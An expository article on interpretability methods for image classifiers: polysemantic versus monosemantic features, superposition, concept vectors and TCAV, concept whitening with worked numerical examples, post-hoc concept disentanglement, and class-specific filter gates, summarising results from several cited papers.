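# Making neural network features match human concepts: one concept per feature or concepts shared across classes

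## Features, concepts and classes

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, one layer after another, and bases its output on the last list. An image classifier sorts photographs into fixed classes, such as bird species, and its last list may hold two thousand numbers. A feature is one number in any of these lists. Other writers call it a neuron, a unit or a filter response. A concept is a property of the input that a person could recognise, such as a red eye or a hooked beak. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal classifier in which each neuron would fire for only one property of this kind, like the colour red or a dog's snout. They found some neurons like this in the models they studied, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

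Several families of methods try to make features match concepts, but they differ on whether a feature should belong to one class or be shared by many. A feature tied to one class is easy to describe, but it often detects only that class. A shared feature can represent something more general, such as a colour, but it often represents several things at once.

When features match concepts, people can read the network's arithmetic as an explanation, for example that a photograph scored high for "cardinal" because it shows a crest and red plumage. They can also compare classes. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) presents the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, a classifier that describes every class by a small fixed number of shared features, typically five. Its descriptions of Rottweiler and Doberman differ only at the head, so a reader learns how the model tells the breeds apart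 without looking at any test photograph. Matching features to concepts also helps people repair networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes work on image generators in which researchers found neurons associated with biased output and rescaled them to control the bias. If such a neuron also encodes something unrelated, rescaling it changes that as well.

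### From photograph to class score

A convolutional network slides many small learned filters over the image. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern appears. The adapted networks in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) had 1,024 feature maps, each with 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 cells. Averaging each map over its cells gives one number per filter, and these numbers form the feature vector f.

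The decision layer then gives every class c a score, or logit, by a weighted sum:

z_c = Σ_k W_ck f_k, or for all classes together, z = Wf.

W_ck is the weight of feature k for class c. Many networks also add a constant for each class, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it made almost no difference to accuracy. They noticed that the weighting can be done before the averaging. Multiplying each feature's map by its weight for a class, then adding the maps cell by cell, shows which parts of the photograph provide evidence for that class.

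The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j). During training, the network receives a photograph and its correct class y, and the loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y. Training adjusts W and all the filters to make this loss small, and the loss does not depend on whether anyone could name a feature.

In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, f has 2,048 entries. With 200 classes, the decision layer has 409,600 weights, and every class uses every feature. This is dense use of features. QPM uses features sparsely, keeping 50 features for the same 200 classes and assigning five to each class. Its weights are 0 or 1, so 1,000 of the 10,000 weights in its decision layer are 1 and the rest are 0. An input can also use features densely, by activating most of them, or sparsely, by activating only a few.

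### Four classes, described three ways

Suppose a classifier has four classes (cardinal, blue jay, convertible and van) and all its weights are 0 or 1. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a full-sized dataset with the same mix, CUBCars, made by merging a collection of bird photographs with one of cars.

In the class-specific version, each of the four features counts towards a single class. Feature 1 counts towards the cardinal, feature 2 towards the jay, and so on. A reader who asks why the network chose "cardinal" learns that the cardinal feature was on. The feature's map may still show which part of the photograph mattered, but the table explains very little, and it can't be used to compare a cardinal with a jay because they share no features. Norrenbrock and colleagues object that in such models "classes are represented with themselves".

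For the version with shared concepts, suppose that all the convertibles in the training photographs are red and all the vans blue. Each class now counts two features:

| Feature | Cardinal | Blue jay | Convertible | Van | Fires on (red convertibles, blue vans) | Fires on (cars of every colour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | crest | crest |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | wheel | wheel |
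| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | red | black face mask, or folding roof |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | blue | black necklace, or sliding door |

A photograph of a cardinal activates the features "crest" and "red". If an active feature has the value 1, the logits are 2 for the cardinal, 1 for the jay (it has a crest), 1 for the convertible (it is red) and 0 for the van. Softmax gives the cardinal 53 per cent, and the loss is 0.63. Training can lower the loss without changing the table by making active features larger. At a value of 5, the cardinal gets almost 99 per cent. The table alone shows that the network distinguishes a cardinal from a jay by colour and from a convertible by crest and wheels, and the photographs do differ in these ways.

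Suppose the cars are repainted in every colour and the network is trained again with the same table. Training still rewards feature 3 for firing on cardinals and convertibles, but the two no longer share a colour or anything else a person would point to. In this polysemantic version, the feature can satisfy the table by responding both to the black mask around a cardinal's beak and to a folding roof. The 0/1 table and the logits for the cardinal photograph are the same as in the shared version, but the meaning of the convertible's single point has changed. It used to reflect red that was in the photograph, whereas now the convertible scores because the mask activates a feature that also stands for folding roofs, even though the photograph contains no folding roof.

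That stray point is interference, which occurs when a concept that is present triggers the response meant for another. For a feature of strength f_d, Norrenbrock and colleagues write interference as f_d times the difference between the list of classes the feature serves and the list of classes that have the concept in view. For feature 3 and a cardinal's mask, the lists differ only by the convertible. Splitting the feature into a mask feature and a roof feature would remove the point and raise the cardinal's score from 53 to 61 per cent. The answer would stay the same because the cardinal was already ahead. Norrenbrock and colleagues expect interference to fall mostly on classes with low scores, because training would have removed it where it threatened the right answer. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect it. A reader who trusted the table would still conclude that cardinals and convertibles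 look alike in some respect.

### What "one concept per feature" leaves open

The phrase combines three counts: how many concepts a feature responds to, how many features respond to a concept, and how many classes use a concept. As the example shows, the number of classes that use a feature doesn't determine how many concepts it responds to. The cardinal and convertible classes both use the red feature, which responds to one concept, and the mask-or-roof feature, which responds to two. A feature used by only one class can also respond to one concept or several. A feature used only for convertibles might respond only to folding roofs, while one used only for cardinals might respond to both red plumage and trays of sunflower seeds, if people tend to photograph cardinals at feeders.

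A feature that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. The distinction depends on which concepts count as related. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, distinguishes a polysemantic neuron, which fires for dice and for poetry, from a faceted one, which fires for knives, forks and spoons and could reasonably be labelled "cutlery". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes the same distinction, using "multifaceted" for neurons that fire for many types of thing, related or not. No one has a formal test for shared meaning, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes its definition as subjective for now.

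An informal way to test whether a feature represents one concept is to propose a property that its triggers share, then check whether other things with that property also activate it. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, discusses a neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If the neuron detects sleekness, which cats and cars might share, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, but in experiments on neurons of this sort they did not. The test is good at ruling out a proposed common property but weaker as proof that none exists, since the network may respond to a property people have no word for. The opposite error is to see one concept where the network has two. Norrenbrock and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires for black and for brown. A person would group both under "dark", though the network may treat them as separate concepts.

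In the table, each concept has its own feature or shares one with other concepts. Networks also spread a concept over a combination of features, so that no single feature shows whether the concept is present. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls this a distributed representation. It can be fairly sparse, using two to five neurons, or fairly dense, using 10 to 20 per cent of a layer or more.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

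Superposition means storing more concepts than there are features by giving concepts overlapping directions in feature space. (Elhage and colleagues call the property of the input a "feature" and the coordinate a "neuron", so their "more features than dimensions" means the same thing.) Reading off one concept then picks up part of another, which is interference again, this time inside the layer. Superposition is worthwhile when concepts are sparse, meaning few inputs contain them, because concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

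Superposition makes polysemantic features unavoidable, since there are not enough features to go round. The reverse does not hold, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a short demonstration. Start with two concepts, crest and red, on two features, one each. Then rotate the whole arrangement by 45 degrees. Up to a constant factor, the features become

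g₁ = crest − red and g₂ = crest + red.

Features g₁ and g₂ now each respond to both concepts, so anyone who inspects them one at a time will call them polysemantic. But the two features hold only two concepts, which still lie at right angles and don't interfere. Half the sum of g₁ and g₂ gives exactly crest, with no red component. The features are hard to read only because of the choice of axes.

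*What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that neurons can also come to represent unrelated concepts by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. In the paper's account, the random starting weights can link several concepts to the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can then preserve those links. Widening a network therefore doesn't guarantee that each neuron will represent only one concept.

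QPM is harder to classify. Norrenbrock and colleagues hold that its 0/1 decision layer rules out superposition in the final features but leaves polysemanticity, which makes it a good place to study polysemanticity alone. They define superposition as computing along overlapping directions that do not coincide with single neurons, and a layer that only adds up whole features does not do this. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses the word more broadly. Its definition includes 100 neurons that each represent both a property of Python code and a property of romance novels, with the context determining which applies. The repainted cars fit this broader definition because they put six concepts on four features, and the presence of a crest or a wheel determines whether feature 3 means a mask or a roof. The claim about QPM therefore holds in the narrower sense, while the rotated pair is free of superposition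 in both senses. According to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, researchers and grantmakers often treat the two as the same thing, which leads to confused research proposals.

Splitting the mask-or-roof feature into two features is an example of disentanglement, which Cirillo and colleagues define as converting a polysemantic signal into monosemantic components. In work on generative models, the word instead means recovering the few underlying factors that produced the data. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, argue that the two senses coincide once people supply labels, because annotators label the factors they perceive, and those factors are concepts. Without labels, they point out, infinitely many sets of factors can fit the same data, and a person may be unable to interpret the set a network learns.

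### The bird photographs

Most experiments on these methods use a dataset that comes with such labels. Wah, Branson and colleagues describe CUB-2011 in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about 60 for most species. Each photograph comes with the positions of 15 body parts and yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes. The attributes fall into 28 groups, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of one part. Belly colour, for example, has 15 options.

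The dataset is unusually well suited to studying shared concepts. All 200 species have the same basic parts, so a blue belly or a cone-shaped beak can recur across many of them. Some species, including many of the sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert bird watchers. A QPM with 50 features and five per class has to use each feature for 20 species on average.

The labels are a convenient measure, but they do not cover everything a network might detect in a bird. Wah and colleagues took the vocabulary from an online tool for identifying species and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, to apply it. They warn that such annotations are more prone to error and personal judgement than class labels are. Caltech also warns that some of the photographs appear in ImageNet, the large collection on which many networks train before CUB-2011, so a network may already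 have been trained on part of its test set.

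## Aligning each feature with a labelled concept

When people have labelled photographs for a concept, the most direct way to find it in a network is to use those labels. Researchers can leave the network unchanged and search its feature space for the direction that best represents the concept, or they can change the network so that the concept aligns with a single feature. With either method, the concept can be shared across all classes.

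### Concept vectors

The features of a layer can serve as coordinates, so that each photograph becomes a point in a space with one axis per feature. A concept activation vector, or concept vector for short, is a direction in this space that stands for a concept. Kim and colleagues introduced the method in 2018, and Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, set out how it works. The researcher collects photographs that show the concept and a random set for contrast, runs both through the network and records the activations a at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets apart with the rule

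a · v + b > 0 if the concept is present.

The concept vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets. In practice, the classifiers are right 80 to 95 per cent of the time.

To test whether a class depends on the concept, the researcher takes photographs of that class, moves each one's activations slightly along v, and checks whether the class's logit rises. The TCAV score ("testing with concept activation vectors") is the fraction of photographs for which it does. At the final features, where only the linear decision layer follows, the same step along v changes the logit by the same amount for every photograph, so the score can only be 0 or 1, whereas earlier layers can give scores in between.

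The result also depends on the layer, so a concept vector describes a single layer and not the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes, and tested how the concept "cross" affected the class "solid red squares". Crosses appeared to count for the class at one layer and against it at the next, even though the classifiers recognised shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer.

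### Why concept vectors overlap

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, argued that directions found after training can look alike even when the concepts have little in common. If the whole cloud of data points lies far from the origin, arrows from the origin to any two groups of photographs point almost the same way. Subtracting the mean fixes this, and a linear classifier with an intercept is unaffected because shifting all the points changes only the intercept. Strongly correlated features are harder to deal with. They stretch the cloud into a long, thin shape, and two groups at the same end of it lie in nearly the same direction from the centre, however different they are.

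Concept vectors can also overlap because the concepts occur together. Suppose a network's first feature is 1 when a bird has a crest and 0 otherwise, and its second is 1 when the bird is red and 0 otherwise. Among ten photographs, four show both concepts, four show neither, one shows only a crest and one shows only red. A common way to compute a concept vector is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. For the crest, this gives (1, 0.8) − (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.6), and for red it gives (0.6, 1). The cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is 0.88, even though the network keeps the concepts on separate features. A linear classifier could do better here, since the first feature alone shows whether there is a crest. If the features are noisy, however, redness is useful extra evidence of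 a crest, so the classifier will use the second feature as well.

Nicolson and colleagues measured the effect by training networks on three versions of Elements. When colour and shape were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively similar. When triangles were the only red shapes, the vectors were slightly similar. When the two concepts occurred only together, their vectors were almost as similar as repeated estimates of the same concept. Colours that exclude one another often had negative similarity, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

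Overlap of this kind can make an explanation wrong. In the version where only triangles could be red, Nicolson and colleagues tested the class "striped triangles", whose label depends only on stripes and shape. Red still received a high TCAV score. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles among its 5,000 test images, so they think it probably didn't rely on redness. The argument isn't conclusive, because a network could give redness a small weight without making mistakes, and TCAV counts only whether the logit rises, not by how much. But the high score would mislead anyone who read it as evidence that colour mattered much.

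### Concept whitening

Chen and colleagues proposed shaping the feature space during training. Their concept whitening layer replaces a batch normalisation layer, a common component that gives every feature a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Concept whitening does the same, but also removes the correlations between features and rotates the axes of the feature space towards chosen concepts.

The layer first centres the features by subtracting their mean μ. It then multiplies them by a whitening matrix W that satisfies

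WᵀW = Σ⁻¹,

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds each feature's variance and each pair's covariance. The covariance of the new features is WΣWᵀ, which equals the identity matrix, so every feature has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated.

Many matrices satisfy this condition. If Q is orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects, then (QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀQQᵀW = WᵀW, so QᵀW whitens the data just as well. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to place the concepts. Writing ψ(x) for the whitened features of photograph x, and X_j for the n_j example photographs of concept j, they choose the columns q_j of Q to maximise

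Σ_j (1/n_j) Σ_{x in X_j} q_j · ψ(x), subject to QᵀQ = I.

The examples of concept j should, on average, have high values on axis j. The objective does not penalise other photographs for having high values on that axis, so only the whitening and the right angles between axes keep the concepts separate.

### An example in two dimensions

Take four photographs, one for each combination of crest and red, and a network whose two features mix the concepts:

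| Photograph | Features | Centred | Whitened | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crest and red | (11.8, 13.0) | (1.8, 3.0) | (0.2, 1.4) | (1, 1) |
| crest only | (12.6, 11.0) | (2.6, 1.0) | (1.4, −0.2) | (1, −1) |
| red only | (7.4, 9.0) | (−2.6, −1.0) | (−1.4, 0.2) | (−1, 1) |
| neither | (8.2, 7.0) | (−1.8, −3.0) | (−0.2, −1.4) | (−1, −1) |

The mean is (10, 10). Both features have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. Writing matrices row by row,

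Σ = [5, 4; 4, 5] and W = [2/3, −1/3; −1/3, 2/3].

Multiplying W by itself gives [5/9, −4/9; −4/9, 5/9], which is Σ⁻¹, as required. For the first photograph, whitening gives 2/3 × 1.8 − 1/3 × 3.0 = 0.2 and −1/3 × 1.8 + 2/3 × 3.0 = 1.4.

After whitening, the two crested birds average (0.8, 0.6) and the two red birds average (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are at right angles, so they can be the columns of Q, which rotates the axes by 37 degrees. The first photograph then has the value 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1 on the crest axis. The rotation raises the objective from 1.6 to 2.

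Measured from the origin, the angle between the average crested bird and the average red bird is only 4 degrees in the raw features. Centring widens it to 70 degrees, and whitening widens it to 90. The recovery is exact because crest and red are independent in these four photographs, so knowing that a bird has a crest doesn't help predict its colour.

### Training the layer

A real network has to learn Q while its other weights are changing, so Chen and colleagues alternate between two tasks. For most batches, they hold Q fixed and train the rest of the network on ordinary classification, updating μ and W as moving averages. Every 20 batches, they hold the rest fixed, feed in examples of each concept and update Q. The concept examples can come from a different dataset, so the main dataset needs no concept labels.

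An ordinary gradient step would leave Q no longer orthogonal. The Cayley update avoids this. With G as the gradient of the loss (the negative of the objective) and A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ, the new matrix is

(I + ηA/2)⁻¹ (I − ηA/2) Q.

Swapping the rows and columns of A reverses its sign, so the factor in front of Q is a pure rotation. A search sets the step size η at each update. In the example above, starting from Q = I with η = 0.1, the first update would turn the axes by about 7 of the 37 degrees.

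In a convolutional network, each feature is a map. The layer treats every cell of the map as a separate sample when it whitens, but the objective uses one number per photograph. To get that number, Chen and colleagues take the maximum of each small region of the map, then average those maxima.

### The results of 2020

Chen and colleagues tested the layer in four standard networks that classify scenes in the Places365 dataset. They took the concepts from MS COCO, a set of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object, and cropped out each object as an example. In each run they picked three concepts at random, replaced one normalisation layer in a trained network and trained the network for one more pass over the data. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the percentage of photographs for which the highest-scoring class is correct, averaged over five runs and the choice of layer.

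| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

All the differences are below one percentage point. The gains of 0.2 points are too small to credit to whitening, especially since the altered networks had an extra round of training. Raising the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point.

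Chen and colleagues measured how well the sixteenth layer of ResNet18 separated photographs of seven concepts. They divided the average cosine similarity between photographs of different concepts by the average similarity between photographs of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in the standard network and 0.35 with concept whitening. The similarity between different concepts alone fell from about 0.74 to about 0.05. Whitening is designed to lower such similarities, so the results confirm that the constraint carried over to concept photographs, but not that each axis responds to a single concept.

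The third network was a test of whether the labels alone would have been enough. It kept batch normalisation and added an auxiliary loss, an extra training term that pushed its first few features to classify the seven concepts. Its ratio was 0.85, and the similarity between concepts stayed at about 0.74. A network can therefore learn to detect labelled concepts while its activations for them still point in similar directions. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the similarity covers all the layer's features, while the auxiliary loss acts on only a few.

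Chen and colleagues also measured how well each axis detects its concept, using the AUC, which is the chance that a random photograph with the concept has a higher value on that axis than a random one without it. At the sixteenth layer, the AUC was 0.99 for "airplane", 0.97 for "person" and 0.91 for "bed". Across 14 concepts, the whitened axes generally did better than concept vectors or the best single filter of a standard network.

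At the second layer, the AUC for "airplane" was only 0.82, and the top photographs on that axis showed white or grey objects against blue backgrounds. The "bed" axis responded to warm colours. In these cases, the axis responds to whatever approximation of the intended concept the layer can compute. Chen and colleagues see these axes as a way to discover the simpler patterns from which a network builds a concept.

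### Axes without an assigned concept

A layer with 512 features and seven labelled concepts has 505 unlabelled axes. These are uncorrelated with the labelled ones, but the objective does not include them, so any rotation among them scores equally well. There is no particular reason to expect any one of them to match a concept, yet the network can use them all.

Chen and colleagues trained a network to recognise malignant skin lesions and assigned axes to "age under 20" and "size of at least 10 mm". To measure an axis's importance, they shuffled its values among the photographs and recorded how much the loss grew. Age made almost no difference, and size mattered more than roughly three quarters of the axes. The most important axis, the 76th, had no label, so an explanation based on the labelled axes omits the feature the network relies on most. The axis's strongest responses seemed to follow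 the borders of lesions, and an irregular border is a well-known sign of melanoma. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors label this concept so that a future network can include an axis for it.

### Later tests of purity

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage, which is information in a concept's value beyond the concept itself. They trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left "is a 3" without an axis. In most runs, only one of the two concepts had a high AUC, so they examined a run in which both exceeded 0.9. That run also passed the other checks that Chen and colleagues had used.

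They then trained a separate network to identify the concepts from the map of a single axis, and it could recover any of the three from any axis, labelled or not, with over 95 per cent accuracy. One reason is that the AUC uses a single number per map, while the full map contains much more information. The other is that uncorrelated features can still depend on each other. If one feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is its square, their correlation is zero, even though the first completely determines the second.

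This is a hard test to pass, because a filtered image of a digit often still looks like the digit. The decision layer in this network received only the average of each map, so it could not use everything the separate network found. Its weights were still misleading, because the axis for "is a 1" had a weight of 0.874 and the axis for "is a 2" had 0.056, although both concepts matter equally to the task. Presumably other axes supplied the information about 2s.

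Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, tested single numbers as well as full maps. Their impurity score measures how well the value for one concept predicts another concept, compared with how well the true labels predict each other, so it doesn't penalise correlations already present in the labels. On synthetic images and tables with known concepts, full maps leaked more information about other concepts than single numbers did. Even with single numbers, concept whitening was at least as impure as methods that used no concept labels. Concept bottleneck models, which first predict the labelled concepts and then decide from those predictions, were the purest.

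The methods kept the same ranking whether the concepts were independent or strongly related, so correlation between concepts can't be the only cause of the leakage. The objective is a plausible second cause, because it rewards high average values for a concept's own examples but does not restrict what else the exact values encode.

### Correlated concepts on uncorrelated axes

Real concepts are often related, and whitening can then spoil features that were already pure. In the ideal network with ten photographs, where crest and red usually occur together, each feature stands for one concept. But their correlation is 0.6, so whitening has to change them. The symmetric whitening matrix is W = [2.37, −0.79; −0.79, 2.37], and the best rotation leaves its axes where they are:

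| Photograph | How many | Original features | Crest axis | Red axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crest and red | 4 | (1, 1) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| crest only | 1 | (1, 0) | 1.58 | −1.58 |
| red only | 1 | (0, 1) | −1.58 | 1.58 |
| neither | 4 | (0, 0) | −0.79 | −0.79 |

The axes are now uncorrelated, but the crest axis no longer measures only crests. A crested red bird gets half the value of a crested bird of another colour. Leakage has also increased. With the original crest feature, you could correctly guess whether the bird was red in eight photographs out of ten, but with the whitened value you can tell in all ten. The AUC doesn't reflect these changes, because every bird with a crest still has a higher value than every bird without one.

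Further training of the earlier layers couldn't avoid the conflict, because two axes that each depended only on their own concept would be correlated, as the concepts are, and whitening leaves no correlation between axes. In a convolutional network the conflict may be milder than in the example, because the layer removes correlations between map cells, and two concepts that appear in different places in the same photograph may be less correlated there.

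Chen and colleagues noted that "airplane" and "sky" tend to occur together and that full decorrelation may be too strong a requirement. They suggested grouping concepts into topics, allowing correlations within a topic and removing them between topics. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found high correlations among the attribute labels of CUB-2011, the bird dataset, and therefore argued that decorrelation is a poor measure of concept quality.

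Several later methods relax or move the constraint. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) adds a condition that preserves the relation between a broad concept and its narrower concepts. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) whitens only partially by stopping the iterative calculation of W early, for example after two rounds.

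*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that combine labelled concept features with unlabelled ones. Whitening removes only linear dependence between the two groups, so the paper compares it with a penalty on mutual information, which is zero only when the groups are fully independent. Independence is a reasonable aim there because the unlabelled features should not duplicate the concepts. Requiring independence between the concepts themselves would be stricter than decorrelating them, and Mahinpei and colleagues recommend it only for concepts one believes to be independent.

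Concept whitening is nevertheless still used in its original form. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies the same whitening and rotation to networks that classify materials.

### Separating concept vectors after training

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, leave the network unchanged and adjust the concept vectors. They stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix C, so that CCᵀ lists the cosine similarity of every pair, and minimise

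L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖².

The first term keeps each vector close to the direction in which activations differ when its concept is present. Alone, it gives the difference of averages used for the ten photographs. The second term is the sum of the squared similarities between the vectors of different concepts, and α sets its weight. A variant gives extra weight to chosen pairs, so the method can concentrate on the vectors that overlap most.

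They tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labelled with 40 attributes, where beards and neckties often appear together. They also generated images of artificial birds in which each type of beak came with a particular type of tail 70 per cent of the time. In two networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, 300 rounds of adjustment made the vectors almost or completely orthogonal. The average AUC usually rose at first, then fell and settled slightly below its starting point.

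Results for individual concepts differed from the average. In VGG16 on CelebA, detection improved most for "pale skin", hardly changed for "black hair" and worsened most for "young". Within groups of related attributes, some vectors became better detectors and others worse. The results also depended on α. With values between 0.0001 and 1, the vectors became orthogonal and the average AUC was slightly higher than without the second term. With much larger values, the AUC collapsed, because almost any set of perpendicular vectors satisfies the second term, even if they don't point at the concepts.

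Whether orthogonal vectors are more accurate depends on where the overlap came from. For the ideal network with ten photographs, the differences of averages were (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). The nearest orthogonal pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is how the network stores the concepts. Suppose a second network stores crest along (1, 0.6) and red along (0.6, 1), and we show it photographs in which the two concepts are independent. The differences of averages are the same as before, so we can't tell the two networks apart by the similarity between these vectors. The adjusted pair is also the same, but it is wrong for the second network, where adding (1, 0) to the activations adds 1.56 units of crest and removes 0.94 units of red.

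Changing activations along a vector and observing the result gives better evidence. Erogullari and colleagues added the original and adjusted versions of a "necktie" vector to the internal code of an image generator. Both added a necktie, but the original also added moustaches and glasses, while the adjusted version changed the rest of the face much less. They demonstrated this on only a handful of pictures.

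They also ran a controlled test of removing a concept. They stamped a date on 40 per cent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 per cent of the others, so that the network learned to use the stamp as a shortcut. They then added a white box to half of the stamped photographs and a tenth of the rest, so that stamp and box were correlated. Subtracting the original stamp vector made the network only slightly more accurate on photographs that all carried the stamp and considerably less accurate on clean ones, because it suppressed related concepts too. With the adjusted vector, the network performed well on both sets. Erogullari and colleagues created the correlation when they built the dataset, as in the first of the two networks above, and this is the kind of case that favours orthogonal vectors. With a concept such as "young", which may share visible signs with other attributes, some of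 the overlap could belong to the concept itself.

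## Reserving each filter for one class

Concept labels take work to collect, but every classifier already has class labels. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used class labels to give filters simpler roles. In an ordinary network, one filter responds to many classes and one class activates many filters. They call this filter-class entanglement and regard it as one of the main reasons such networks are hard to interpret. A filter that responds to a mixture of objects, parts, textures and colours is hard to describe briefly. They therefore proposed training each filter in the last convolutional layer to respond to only one or a few classes.

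Earlier networks had also reserved filters for classes, mainly to improve accuracy. Their designers assigned filters to classes before training and gave every class the same number. Liang and colleagues instead learn the assignment during training, so the number of filters can vary by class and similar classes can share them.

### The class-specific gate

The gate is a matrix G with a row for each of the C classes and a column for each of the K filters. The entry G_ck is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly class c is linked to filter k.

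During training, a photograph can take two paths. On the standard path, all the feature maps go to the decision layer. On the gated path, the network first multiplies each map by its filter's entry in the row for the correct class. For a photograph of a cardinal, filters whose cardinal entry is 0 contribute nothing. The gated path needs the correct label, so the trained network uses only the standard path.

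Liang and colleagues call filters ideally class-specific if every column of G can be one-hot, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, while the gated path still classifies about as well as the standard one. This is hard to achieve in the four-class example, where crest, wheel, red and blue each served two classes. A one-hot gate has to assign crest to either the cardinal or the jay. Suppose it assigns crest to the cardinal, blue to the jay, red to the convertible and wheel to the van. On the gated path, a jay keeps only blue, which counts equally for jay and van, so the two classes tie at 37 per cent each and the loss is 1.01 instead of 0.63. The other three classes end in similar ties.

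Training can reserve each feature for one class by making it count only towards that class. But if a crest feature is reserved for cardinals, a jay's crest would count towards the cardinal class on the standard path and cancel the advantage the jay class gets from blue plumage. To avoid this, the crest feature has to stop firing on jays, so it ends up detecting cardinals instead of crests.

Liang and colleagues relaxed the ideal for two reasons. Several classes often share one high-level feature, so a strict division of filters rarely holds. Gradient descent also has difficulty searching among matrices of zeros and ones. The relaxed gate allows any values from 0 to 1, provided that the largest entry in each column is 1, so a crest filter can have a 1 for both birds. The full loss is

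L = CE(p) + λ₁ CE(pᴳ) + λ₂ d(‖G‖₁, g).

CE is the cross-entropy, p and pᴳ are the probabilities from the standard and gated paths, and ‖G‖₁ is the sum of all entries in G. The penalty d is zero while this sum is at most g, and grows once the sum exceeds g. Every column contains at least one 1, so the sum can't be less than K, and g has to be at least K. The value of g limits how much sharing the gate allows. In the example, the sum is 8 if all four features serve both of their classes. With g = 4, the penalty is zero only if every column is one-hot.

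The gate blocks most of the maps, so the gated path produces a much weaker gradient than the standard one. Liang and colleagues therefore alternated between the paths. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they used the gated path in one of every three epochs (passes through the training data). In those epochs, they updated G and the network together, using the last two terms of the loss. After each update, they divided every column of G by its largest entry and clipped the values to between 0 and 1. In the other epochs, they updated only the network, using the first term.

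### Accuracy and the mutual information score

The table compares standard training with gate training. The PASCAL VOC images are cropped photographs of six kinds of animal. Gate density is the mean of the entries in G, and its minimum is 1/C.

| Dataset | Classes | Filters | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, gate | Gate density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64 | 0.9169 | 0.9192 | 0.1000 |
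| ImageNet | 1,000 | 512 | 0.6976 | 0.6784 | 0.0016 |
| PASCAL VOC | 6 | 2,048 | 0.8447 | 0.8518 | 0.1996 |

Liang and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable or slightly better. That description is fair for the two small datasets, but on ImageNet the gate lowered accuracy by almost two percentage points.

The gate's density of 0.1000 on CIFAR-10 is the minimum for ten classes, so every column must be one-hot to within rounding, and the relaxed gate in this network therefore matches the strict one. But across 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues counted about six filters per class that served only that class and about four that classes shared, so the amount of sharing must have varied between networks.

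Strict one-hot columns could not have worked on ImageNet, because 512 filters would leave at least 488 of the 1,000 classes without one. The entries of the relaxed gate add up to about 820, which is less than one full filter per class on average.

To measure how class-specific the filters had become, Liang and colleagues introduced the mutual information score (MIS). Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let M_kc be the mutual information between filter k's average activation and whether the photograph belongs to class c. The score takes the best class for each filter and averages over the filters:

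MIS = (1/K) Σ_k max_c M_kc.

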